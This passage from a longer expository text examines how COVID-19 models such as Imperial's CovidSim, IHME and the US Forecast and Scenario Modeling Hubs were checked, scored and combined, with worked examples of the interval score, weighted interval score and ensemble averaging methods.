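The policies rank in the same order for every R0, which is the kind of conclusion exploratory analysis can support. Projected deaths vary more. From the lowest R0 to the highest, they rise by a third without measures and nearly double under all four measures. The fatality ratio matters even more. Ferguson and colleagues gave it a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%, which alone would give their estimate of 510,000 deaths a range of about 230,000 to 790,000, but they published the estimate without a range.

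Report 9 concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. Hospitals could have coped under mitigation only if the model had overstated peak demand eightfold. Until a few days earlier, planners had assumed half as much demand for critical care, but even that would have been four times what hospitals could handle. This margin doesn't account for voluntary changes in behavior, which the model left out. Apart from the effects of the listed measures, simulated people kept meeting each other at the same rate however many of them were dying. If fear alone would have kept people at home, the peak might have been far lower.

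### Why the death toll could not test it

Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths if there were no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely. But they also wrote that they "would predict" that many deaths, which made the projection sound like a forecast.

Suppose someone subtracts the actual toll from the projected one. Then

projected deaths − actual deaths = effect of policy + effect of voluntary caution + model error

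We know the gap between the deaths the model projected and the deaths that occurred, but not how much of it was due to the lockdown. A defender of the model can therefore attribute the whole gap to the lockdown, and a critic can attribute it all to the model's error. More data on British deaths would not settle the question, because Britain did lock down. Data from a country that imposed no lockdown would not settle it either, because people there would still have changed their behaviour in response to the news.

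The model's parts are easier to test than its overall projection. Researchers could later measure the fatality ratio and the early growth rate, and could check immediately whether the program worked as its developers had described.

### Whether the code could be trusted

Imperial did not release the code immediately. Chawla (2020) reported in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* that software engineers who saw it called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess". The critic who called it "horrible" added that this was to be expected because scientists are seldom software specialists.

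Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the simulation for CODECHECK, a scheme he had co-founded to test whether others can reproduce published computations. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. His output was identical to the files Ferguson had supplied, and mostly within 5% of the figures in Report 9. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, the small differences from the report arose because the new version used a slightly different population file, averaged ten runs instead of using one, and always gave the same result from the same random seeds. Using a single run had made little difference, since Rice and colleagues found total deaths varied by only about 5% between runs.

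Eglen had checked a rewritten version called CovidSim, because Imperial had not released the original code. Another group later got access to the original code and reproduced the published results exactly, though only on Microsoft's cloud service. Their attempts on a Linux machine failed.

Reproduction is a weaker check than verification, because a rerun repeats any programming error. A rerun also doesn't reveal mismatches between the inputs and the paper, which somebody has to find by comparing the two. Rice and colleagues found one such mismatch. Closing schools in Report 9 was also supposed to close three-quarters of universities, but the released input file for one mitigation scenario left out the university closures. Programmers, including the video-game developer John Carmack, examined the code itself. Carmack reported that the bugs were generally in parts of the program that the simulations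 did not use.

Eglen did not review the epidemiology, so a model could pass his check even if its assumptions were wrong. The results of a different Imperial paper, which estimated how well lockdowns and other measures had worked across Europe, also passed, as Eglen (2020) recorded in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*. Researchers from Lund University and elsewhere then argued in *Nature* that the paper's model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions, according to Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*.

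### Which inputs mattered

A *global sensitivity analysis* varies many inputs together across their plausible ranges and measures how much each contributes to the spread in the output. Researchers at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, carried one out on CovidSim with colleagues in Britain and Poland. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* notes that this was possible only because Ferguson's team had released the code.

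CovidSim had 940 input parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from Imperial, the CWI team picked 60 for exploratory trials and kept 19 for the main analysis. They varied each uniformly over a range based on data or expert opinion.

Testing every combination of three values for each of 19 inputs would take 3¹⁹ runs, more than a billion. The team used 3,000 for each of two suppression scenarios. They started with every input at a central value and fitted a simple approximation to the model's output. They then tried new values and compared each result with the approximation's prediction. They sampled an input more finely where the approximation's error was largest, and used almost no runs on inputs that made little difference to the output.

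The contribution of input i is its Sobol index,

S_i = V_i / V

where V is the variance of projected deaths and V_i is the part due to that input alone. Three inputs together accounted for about half of the variance in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the amount by which distancing reduced contacts in the community, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The latent period mattered most only near the start. After that the answer depended mainly on how people behaved, which no amount of laboratory work on the virus could have supplied.

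The team also compared the uncertainty in the model's inputs with the uncertainty in its projected deaths. On average, an input's standard deviation was 19.5% of its mean. For projected deaths, the figure was 61% in the first scenario, about three times as large, and 39% in the second, twice as large. The tripling is less serious than it sounds, because the ratio compares the combined effect of 19 inputs with the uncertainty of an average one. Multiplying just eight such inputs together would also triple the uncertainty.

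The spread in the results is a better reason for concern, because a minister who saw only the standard run would not have known about it. Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths for the first scenario. The mean across the new runs was almost double that, and a few unlikely runs had five or six times as many. In the second scenario, a run with the standard inputs took about 600 days to reach 50,000 deaths, while others with the same policy took under 200.

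Even these wide ranges did not capture Britain's recorded deaths well, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic initially grew too slowly. The analysis kept R0 and the thresholds for measures fixed within each scenario, and it could not vary the model's structure. A sensitivity analysis covers only the uncertainties the modellers thought of, so the true outcome can fall outside even a wide range.

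### Comparing the model with the first wave

Rice and colleagues compared CovidSim's output with recorded deaths. Report 9 had not modelled the lockdown that Britain imposed, so they used the closest package of measures, which applied all four for three months from late March. The model fitted the deaths best with an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, higher than any value Ferguson's team had tried, and with an epidemic that began earlier than the team had assumed.

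They wrote that the model would have produced a good forecast had its users started it with an R0 of about 3.5. That judgment is generous, because they chose the R0 after seeing the deaths and set the start so that the model produced about 15,600 deaths by 9 April. Much of the agreement therefore comes from fitting. They also acknowledged that changes to other parameters might fit equally well, which is another case of non-identifiability. Still, the exercise shows that the model could produce a first wave like Britain's and that some of its March inputs were probably wrong.

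Antibody surveys gave a more independent check and revealed a discrepancy that a comparison with the death curve could not have shown. In the best-fitting run, about 10% of the population caught the virus in the first wave, but random testing by June had found antibodies in only about 5%. Rice and colleagues suggested that infections had been concentrated among the over-70s, many of them in care homes, so fewer infections caused the same number of deaths. An editorial in the same journal suggested instead that the surveys had missed some immunity.

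The model's low R0 affected the timing of the epidemic more than its projected size. In the SIR formula, raising R0 from 2.4 to 3.5 increases the final share infected only from 88% to 97%. But Rice and colleagues estimated that infections were doubling perhaps every three days in early March, whereas Ferguson's team had introduced infections into the model at a rate that doubled every five days. A new measure takes two to three weeks to show up in hospital numbers. In 15 days, infections grow 8-fold if they double every five days and 32-fold if they double every three, so hospitals had much less warning than the model implied.

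The rerun also confirmed an odd result in the original tables. With R0 at 2.4, three months of case isolation and household quarantine, plus distancing by the over-70s, cut total deaths by 49%. Adding school and university closures lowered the reduction to 29%, or about 100,000 more deaths. The closures held back the first wave, which left more people susceptible. When the closures ended, young people caught the virus and passed it to older people, whose own protection was also ending.

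This result depends on the assumptions that the measures end after a few months and that no vaccine arrives. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that people would apply the finding, out of context, to the wave then under way in universities. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* (2025) modelled 74 countries and gave a median estimate that closures increased deaths in the United Kingdom by 7%. This effect is in the same direction but much smaller, and the estimate also relies on comparing the real epidemic with a simulated one in which schools stayed open.

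### Whether such a model should guide policy

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) thought governments had trusted epidemic models far too much, and pointed to the models' poor record. Modellers had predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 British deaths from swine flu, and 457 people died, so even the lower figure was nearly seven times too high. In 2020 another model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, and 896 people died. This example is more damaging than Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths because Georgia did reopen, as the projection assumed.

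They also saw the danger of defending a projection by saying that policy had prevented the projected outcome. If modellers can attribute the whole difference between projection and outcome to lockdowns, no outcome can count against them. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who treats the lower toll as proof that the model was wrong.

Ioannidis and colleagues also objected, less convincingly, that the Imperial model assumed a 25-fold reduction in deaths, from 510,000 to 20,000, when measures in American cities in 1918 had reduced total deaths by only 10% to 20%. The model calculated the reduction in deaths from the team's assumptions about how much contacts would fall. The weak results of 1918 are also roughly what the model would predict, since the cities lifted their controls and transmission rebounded. Still, the assumed contact reductions were guesses, and the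 sensitivity analysis later showed that they were among the inputs that mattered most.

Ioannidis and colleagues' best argument is that the models left out harms other than COVID-19. Patients with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals, and doctors postponed cancer treatment. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not considered the economic or ethical implications, but they still called suppression the only viable strategy. A model that counts only COVID-19 can't show that suppression does more good than harm, even if it can show that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals. Ioannidis and colleagues also had to rely on projections for the harms, such as 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025 if lockdowns went on for long.

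Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, thought that the forecasters and the critics who marked them wrong were making the same mistake. A quantity has a fat tail if its extreme values, though rare, are so large that they dominate the average. For the deaths X in a pandemic, the chance of exceeding a large number x falls roughly as

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

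The smaller α is, the fatter the tail. When α is 1 or less, the true average is infinite and the average of past observations never converges. Cirillo and Taleb had estimated α at below 1 from 72 historical outbreaks. If that is right, comparing one predicted number with one outcome gives almost no evidence of whether the forecaster understood the risk. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average is in fact finite. The problem remains in practice because the average of the historical record depends almost entirely on its few worst entries.

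Exponential growth helps to explain such tails. Deaths grow as X_t = X_0·e^(rt), and overestimates and underestimates of the growth rate r do not cancel out. Suppose r is equally likely to be 8% or 12% a day for 60 days. Deaths then multiply by 122 or 1,339, an average of 730, whereas growth at the middle rate of 10% multiplies them by only 403. A forecast that uses the best estimate of the growth rate therefore underestimates the average outcome by almost half.

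Taleb and colleagues conclude that greater uncertainty is a reason to act sooner. Passengers who doubt the pilot's skill get off the plane while they can, without first estimating the chance of a crash. For a new contagious disease, they recommend quarantine for travellers, limits on events where one person could infect many, and cheap measures such as masks. They regard lockdowns as a consequence of failing to take these measures early.

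Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the 72 outbreaks were the famous ones, and that thousands of others had probably killed more than 1,000 people without leaving a record. Taleb and colleagues answered that the statistics of extremes is meant to use extremes, and that random selections of 30 outbreaks from the 72 gave similar values of α. Such selections cannot correct for outbreaks missing from the list. Relying on extremes is reasonable for estimating how large pandemics can get. But an official who hears of a new outbreak also needs to know how likely it is to become a pandemic at all, and that estimate depends heavily on the small, forgotten outbreaks.

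It is also unclear where precaution should stop. Ioannidis and colleagues asked whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what price. Taleb and colleagues limit their rule to systemic risks that multiply, but many new infections could meet that description when doctors first detect them. Both sides cite Dutch flood defences, which in densely populated areas aim to withstand floods expected once in 10,000 years. To plan these defences, the Dutch need a probability for extreme tides, though they don't need to predict next year's highest one. Precaution therefore requires some judgement of how likely a disaster is, even when it doesn't require a point forecast. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Taleb and colleagues quote, wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard."

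Taleb and Ioannidis both saw a failure of forecasting, according to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2020). Ioannidis and colleagues also agreed that an immediate lockdown made sense while 50 million deaths seemed possible, but they wanted governments to abandon extreme projections once better data arrived. Taleb and colleagues replied that learning about a disease may change the expected scale of a pandemic but does not make its tail thinner.

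Later evidence supports Ioannidis and colleagues on accuracy. For example, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that 95% prediction intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time while major waves were growing. Later evidence also supports those who took the scale of the danger seriously, since the United States had recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths by mid-2022 despite restrictions and vaccines. Neither result is enough to judge whether long lockdowns did more good than harm, which depends partly on what people would have done without them. Taleb and colleagues mention that restaurants in Sweden lost many of their customers even though the state enforced no lockdown. Under any policy, Britain would probably have had fewer deaths than the projected 510,000 and suffered some of the same economic damage.

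## Weekly COVID-19 forecasts scored as the data arrived

Nobody could score Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths, because it described an epidemic without controls and Britain imposed controls. A forecast of next week's deaths under whatever policies are then in force is much easier to check. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American modellers issued such forecasts every week, archived them with their dates, scored them when the deaths were reported, and refitted their models to the new data. This gave them a track record of the kind weather forecasters already have.

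### The IHME model in spring 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published one of the most influential early models. It forecast daily deaths in each US state up to four months ahead, with a 95% prediction interval for each day. Speakers cited it at White House press conferences, including on 31 March 2020.

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared those intervals with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded. They did not examine the model's assumptions, so anyone with the published numbers could have made the same check. If the 95% intervals had been accurate, recorded deaths would have fallen outside them in about 5% of states. For forecasts made one day ahead, the share outside was 73% on 30 March, 67% on 31 March, 76% on 1 April and 51% on 2 April.

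The errors also changed direction from one day to the next. On 30 March, 47% of locations had fewer deaths than the interval's lower limit, and on 31 March, 51% had more than its upper limit. Reporting delays probably explain some of this, since 30 March was a Monday and some organisations add weekend deaths to a later count. But the intervals were meant to contain the reported number, so they should have allowed for those delays. The forecasts did not improve as the day approached, either. For 1 April, the intervals issued three days ahead contained the outcome in 43% of locations, compared with 24% for those issued one day ahead.

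IHME updated the model several times in April, and coverage one day ahead rose to between 74% and 100%. Marchant and colleagues found that the central estimates were no more accurate than before and the intervals were much wider. In early May IHME made a major revision, which included smoothing the daily death counts before fitting the model to them, and the intervals narrowed again. Forecasts for 2 May issued four days ahead, before the revision, had 88% coverage, while the revised model's forecasts issued one day ahead had 45%. Marchant and colleagues objected that an interval for smoothed deaths describes uncertainty about a trend, whereas a hospital has to cope with the number of patients on a particular day.

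Refitting a model with major revisions produces a partly new model, so the good coverage in late April was a poor guide to how well the early May forecasts would perform.

Models other than IHME's also forecast poorly. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) examined four models of daily deaths in New York State from late March to early June and found that only 10.2% of their predictions came within 10% of the number they were trying to predict. It recommended that evaluators specify their tests in advance, as in a well-run clinical trial. Otherwise a modeller can see the results first and then choose the state, week or measure that makes the model look best.

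### A common format for forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub made it routine to specify forecasts in advance. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Universities, companies, government bodies and a few individuals sent in forecasts every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and evaluates its forecasts of deaths.

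For each state and each of the next four weeks, a team submitted 23 quantiles, each pairing a probability with a number of deaths. If a team's 0.95 quantile for California is 800 deaths, the team gives a 95% chance to 800 deaths or fewer. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles form a 90% interval, and all 23 give a median and 11 intervals, ranging from 10% to 98%. The Hub announced beforehand that it would score every team against the Johns Hopkins counts.

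A public archive recorded when each forecast arrived. Cramer and colleagues included 3,555 submissions, 230 of which teams had sent or changed more than a day after the deadline. Those teams had to state that they were correcting coding mistakes and had used no data from after the deadline.

The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every way policy, behaviour and the virus might change, but most models relied on particular assumptions about them. Only 7 of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

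The Hub also produced two forecasts of its own. Its baseline used the latest week's deaths as the median for each of the next four weeks, and set the width of its intervals from past week-to-week changes. The baseline contains no epidemiology, so a model that cannot beat it gives users little beyond the latest weekly count. The Hub's ensemble combined the submitted forecasts by taking their average at each quantile level until late July 2020, and their median from then on. CDC used the ensemble in its public communications.

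Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024) evaluated their own model's 2021 forecasts of how many critical-care beds COVID-19 patients would occupy in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*. The model represented infection, vaccination and hospital stays in detail, but two weeks ahead it did significantly better than repeating the last observed number in only 4 of 14 areas. Four weeks ahead, it did better against simple statistical methods, beating at least one of them in 7 of the areas and never doing significantly worse. Patients often stay in critical care for weeks, so the latest count is probably a good guide to the near future, and a transmission model probably adds more to forecasts further ahead.

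### Scoring a range

The interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for epidemiologists, charges for width as well as for misses. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the interval, y the outcome, and α the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Then

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

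The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside, and lower scores are better. Suppose two teams forecast next week's deaths in a state and both give a median of 500. One gives a 90% interval of 480 to 520 and the other an interval of 350 to 700. Then 600 people die. Since 2/α is 20, the scores are

narrow interval: 40 + 20 × 80 = 1,640

wide interval: 350 + 0 = 350

If 510 people had died, the narrow interval would have scored 40, which is better than the wider interval's 350. It loses that advantage once the number of deaths falls 16 or more outside its range.

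The multiplier 2/α gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Raising the upper end u by one death always adds one point for width, but saves 2/α points whenever the outcome is higher. The change therefore improves the expected score if the chance of exceeding u is greater than α/2. For a 90% interval, forecasters get the best expected score by putting u where they believe there is a 5% chance of a higher number, and the same reasoning applies to l. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

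The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the median m with K intervals:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_k] / (K + ½)

The Hub used K = 11 for deaths, but two intervals are enough for an example. Suppose the teams above also gave 50% intervals, of 490 to 510 and 440 to 570. With 600 deaths, these have interval scores of 380 and 250, so

narrow forecast: (50 + 0.25 × 380 + 0.05 × 1,640) / 2.5 = 90.8

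wide forecast: (50 + 0.25 × 250 + 0.05 × 350) / 2.5 = 52.0

The wide forecast scores better even though the medians were equally wrong. A forecaster who gives only a median gets a weighted interval score (WIS) equal to the absolute error, here 100 deaths.

The WIS is fairly lenient towards confident forecasts that are badly wrong. The weight α_k/2 cancels the multiplier 2/α_k, so each additional death outside an interval adds the same amount to the score, whether it is a 50% or a 98% interval. The logarithmic score, an older alternative, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero.

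The two scores can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 with another whose mean is 80 and standard deviation 27, when the outcome is 190. The first has the better logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 slightly more probable, while the second has the better (lower) WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because it was closer. If the numbers were hospital beds, a manager preparing for each forecast's 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first and 128 under the second. Bracher and colleagues prefer the WIS for a new epidemic, where large misses are likely, but accept that the logarithmic score may suit users for whom a single badly misguided forecast would be very damaging.

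### Results for deaths and cases

Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The WIS is larger where more people die, and teams did not all forecast the same places and weeks. Cramer and colleagues therefore reported a relative WIS, which adjusts for difficulty and sets the baseline at 1. Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline by scoring below 1. The table shows six of the 28, with results for the 50 states averaged over forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

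| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Hub baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

Only three of the 28 models had coverage of 90% or more for their 95% intervals. The table also shows why users need to look at both coverage and error. IHME's later model was still badly overconfident, but its error was well below the baseline's. The last model in the table had respectable coverage but more than three times the baseline's error, probably because a few of its forecasts were very far off.

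The ensemble was the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. That consistency helps officials, who cannot know beforehand which team will do best next week. Across the teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead.

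Forecasts of reported cases did worse. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. Most were for counties, so many covered the same waves. Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 did for the country as a whole. Coverage of the 95% intervals was as low as 23% for some teams. Only one model kept it at 90% or more for the nation, states and counties, but its team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record leaves out Delta and Omicron, two of the hardest periods.

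Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people usually test positive some time before they die, so a rise in cases gives modellers warning of a rise in deaths. No established data source gives similar warning of a rise in cases. Case forecasts would have given officials more time to act, but they were less reliable.

### When the trend turned

In both evaluations, models generally forecast too few deaths or cases while the numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves of deaths in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the observed deaths less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan they did so at least 95% of the time, but the intervals were very wide. For cases, teams most often forecast a clear increase when the epidemic was already at its peak.

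A model with good recent scores can fail suddenly. Suppose weekly cases have been growing by 30% a week. A model that extends that trend for four weeks forecasts 1.3⁴ = 2.86 times the present number. If growth stops after two weeks, the actual number is 1.3² = 1.69 times the present one, and the forecast is 69% too high. The model's scores during the rise would not have revealed this problem.

A yearly average can also hide poor coverage in turbulent weeks. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain the outcome 97% of the time in 40 quiet weeks and 40% of the time in 12 turbulent ones. Coverage for the year is 84%, which looks like mild overconfidence, but the intervals miss the outcome more often than not in the weeks when a hospital most needs the forecast.

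Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring models only at turning points may reward a model that regularly predicts extreme changes. A forecaster who predicted a surge every week would be right about every surge, and evaluators would never count the false alarms.

The WIS also doesn't measure how well a model predicts when a wave will peak and how high, which planners want to know. Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan (2023), in *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models*, scored successive releases of each model on both. For releases issued three to six weeks before a peak in deaths, the most accurate model was generally within about 15 days of the right date. Errors in the height of the peak were typically around 50%. Of 33 models on CDC's list in July 2021, only four had published enough of their earlier daily forecasts of deaths for this test, which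 can't be done if a team overwrites its old forecasts.

### Why a good score does not carry over

A model's score depends on the rules, habits and variants at the time, and governments kept changing the rules. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, measured how much these changes affected their own projections. In mid-2020 they had projected infections and diagnosed cases in 72 places for 15 September to 31 October, to help choose sites for trials of the Janssen vaccine. They ran five scenarios for each place. For most places, the scenarios assumed that restrictions either stayed the same or eased enough to raise transmission by 10% or 20%, starting six or ten weeks after the data ended. The projected range ran from the lowest central estimate to the highest.

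The number of diagnosed cases fell within the projected range in 27 places and outside it in 45. Most of the misses were underestimates. In Paris, the range for diagnoses over 30 days was 0.41% to 0.52% of the population, and the actual figure was 3.70%.

Houdroge and colleagues then tested 17 possible explanations, including poverty, population density, temperature and how well each model had fitted past data. In the final analysis, the only statistically significant one was whether they had assumed the right policy changes to within about a month. Of the 51 projections that met this condition, 25 were in range, compared with only 2 of the 21 that did not. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a projection being in range were about 15 times as high when the policy assumptions were correct.

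That estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 209, and the ranges came from scenario projections, so they had no stated probability. Still, in the raw counts, projections that guessed policy wrong almost always failed, and even those that guessed it right succeeded only about half the time. How closely a model had fitted earlier deaths and diagnoses, which modellers can check at the time, did not predict whether its projection would be right.

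The Hubs provide further evidence that a model's past scores are a weak guide to its future performance. From February 2021 the US Hub ran an ensemble for cases that favoured models with good recent scores, and Lopez and colleagues found that it did not outperform the simple median, which treats all models alike. Funk (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, found something similar in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where adding more models improved the ensemble but selecting the better ones brought no particular advantage. This evidence is indirect, because dropping weak models also leaves fewer forecasts in the ensemble, which may cancel the benefit of removing them.

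### Influenza and other familiar diseases

Forecasts can also miss rises and falls in seasonal influenza, so novelty is not the whole problem. Influenza returns most winters, and CDC has run forecasting challenges for it every season since 2013–14, apart from 2020–21. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers weekly hospital admissions, which peaked nationally in the week ending 27 December 2025. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals both missed the increase in late December and the decrease in mid-January.

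The ensemble ranked seventh of 39 models that season and was one of only 12 that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Its rank is not a strong argument against using it, because CDC would have needed to know in November which six models would do better.

A German system for forecasting respiratory disease had similar results in 2024–25 (Schienle, 2026). It covered several measures of disease, with eight models for visits to general practitioners and for severe infections treated in hospital. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks. But many models predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too early. For severe infections in hospital, they predicted a peak in late January, but it came in mid-February. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models.

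An ensemble's advantage seems to vary between projects. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covered ten weeks in autumn 2020, also found that the ensemble had good coverage but didn't clearly outperform single models. The US ensemble for COVID-19 deaths had the best overall score of the 28 models. Given Funk's finding about the number of models, a small pool might explain the German and Polish result, but it can't explain why the American influenza ensemble came seventh, because teams submitted 53 models to that project.

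Forecasts seem to be better calibrated on average for familiar diseases, but turning points are not much easier to predict. The failures of COVID-19 forecasts at turning points therefore can't all be due to the virus being new, and more years of data would probably not have removed them.

### Whether the score arrives too late

A four-week-ahead forecast cannot be scored until the four weeks have passed. If infections double every week, they will have grown 16-fold by then, and the hospital will have already hired the staff it needed or failed to. On this view, weekly scoring helps historians and modelers, but not the people who had to act on the forecast.

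The usual reply is that users can see from a model's scores when to stop trusting it, and the IHME case supports this. One day of outcomes across some 50 locations was enough to show that IHME's 95% intervals were far too narrow, since they missed nearly three-quarters of the outcomes. Those outcomes were not independent, but even if they carried only as much information as five independent ones, a model with well-calibrated intervals would miss three or more of the five only about 0.1% of the time. Users could have known that the intervals were too narrow at the beginning of April, before most of the first wave's deaths.

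But scores help users only if somebody acts on them. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, CDC's real-time checks showed that the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases contained the reported number less than half the time across states and territories, even one week ahead. CDC kept posting case forecasts for another 13 months, through further failures, and stopped in December 2021. In the last set it posted, as Omicron spread, the reported number fell outside the 95% interval in most locations, however far ahead the forecast looked, and the WIS was the worst of the period. Under a rule fixed in advance, CDC would have withdrawn the forecasts, or at least attached a warning, a year earlier. Users would have lost some accurate forecasts, but mainly from periods when cases were changing slowly and the latest count was a reasonable guide anyway.

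Scores also give no warning of a model's first failure in a new phase, because its recent record is still good when the trend turns. Disagreement among models may be an earlier signal. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025) tested ensembles on simulated outbreaks and then on Swedish COVID-19 data. The coefficient of variation of the individual forecasts (their standard deviation divided by their mean) helped predict the size of the ensemble's error. A hospital can calculate this on the day forecasts are released and plan for the upper end of the range when the forecasts are far apart. Close agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because models that all assume unchanged behaviour can miss the same turn.

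## The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Some decisions, such as which age groups to offer a booster vaccine in the autumn, need more than four weeks' notice. In December 2020 American modellers set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to look between three months and a year ahead. Nobody could forecast new variants or public behaviour over such a long period, so the organisers asked for scenario projections. These were like the projections in Imperial's Report 9, but they came from several models and included probabilities within each scenario.

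The hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared these projections with what happened. Many of the researchers had helped to run the hub or contributed models to it, and two of them later made some of the sharpest criticisms of the evaluation's method.

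### Four scenarios from two factors

In every round after the first, the organisers chose two factors and gave each two values, making four scenarios. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, compare this to designing an experiment, with the scenarios as the treatments. Some factors are decisions, such as who can have a vaccine, and others are uncertainties that officials don't control, such as how easily a new variant spreads. Of the hub's first 17 rounds, including unpublished ones, six paired a decision with an uncertainty, three paired two decisions and eight paired two uncertainties.

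Modelling each option under different assumptions about an unknown shows whether the best choice depends on it. Round 14, in 2022, compared offering updated boosters to a restricted age range with offering them more widely, under two assumptions about how well a new variant would escape immunity. If the wider programme is worthwhile under both assumptions, officials need not wait to learn more about the variant, but if it is worthwhile under only one, better data could change the decision.

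The organisers usually chose an optimistic and a pessimistic value meant to fall on either side of the true one, based on early studies, expert opinion or surveys of how willing people were to get vaccinated. They did not say how likely each scenario was. Anyone who wanted a single forecast would have had to assign probabilities to the four scenarios and take a weighted average.

Between four and nine teams took part in each round. For each scenario, place and week, they submitted the same 23 quantiles that the Forecast Hub used for deaths. All teams had to use the specified values of the two factors, but they chose many of the other assumptions themselves, so their projections for the same scenario could differ widely.

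### Combining models that disagree

There are two common ways to average such projections. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with two normal distributions. Suppose one model projects 100 patients in a hospital next January, with a standard deviation of 10, and another projects 120, with a standard deviation of 5.

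The *linear opinion pool* averages probabilities. For any number of patients x, it takes each model's probability of x or fewer patients, F₁(x) and F₂(x), and averages them:

F_pool(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x)

*Vincent averaging*, also called quantile averaging, averages numbers of patients instead. For any probability θ, it takes the number that each model gives as its θ quantile, Q₁(θ) and Q₂(θ), and averages those:

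Q_Vincent(θ) = ½Q₁(θ) + ½Q₂(θ)

Both methods give a mean of 110. The variance of the pool is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, here (10² + 5²)/2 + 10² = 162.5. Vincent averaging of two normal distributions gives another normal distribution, whose standard deviation is the average of the models' standard deviations, here (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5.

| | Linear opinion pool | Vincent average |
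|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| 95% interval | 84 to 128 | 95 to 125 |
| Chance of more than 125 patients | 8.2% | 2.3% |

The pool has two peaks, near 100 and 120, while the Vincent average has one peak at 110, which is not the most likely number in either model. The probability that a hospital with 125 beds runs out is more than three times as high under the pool as under the Vincent average.

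The contrast grows as the models' means move apart. If the means were 80 and 140, the pool's standard deviation would rise to 31, but the Vincent average would not change. Its 95% interval would still be 95 to 125, a range that has about a 6% chance under one model and about 0.1% under the other.

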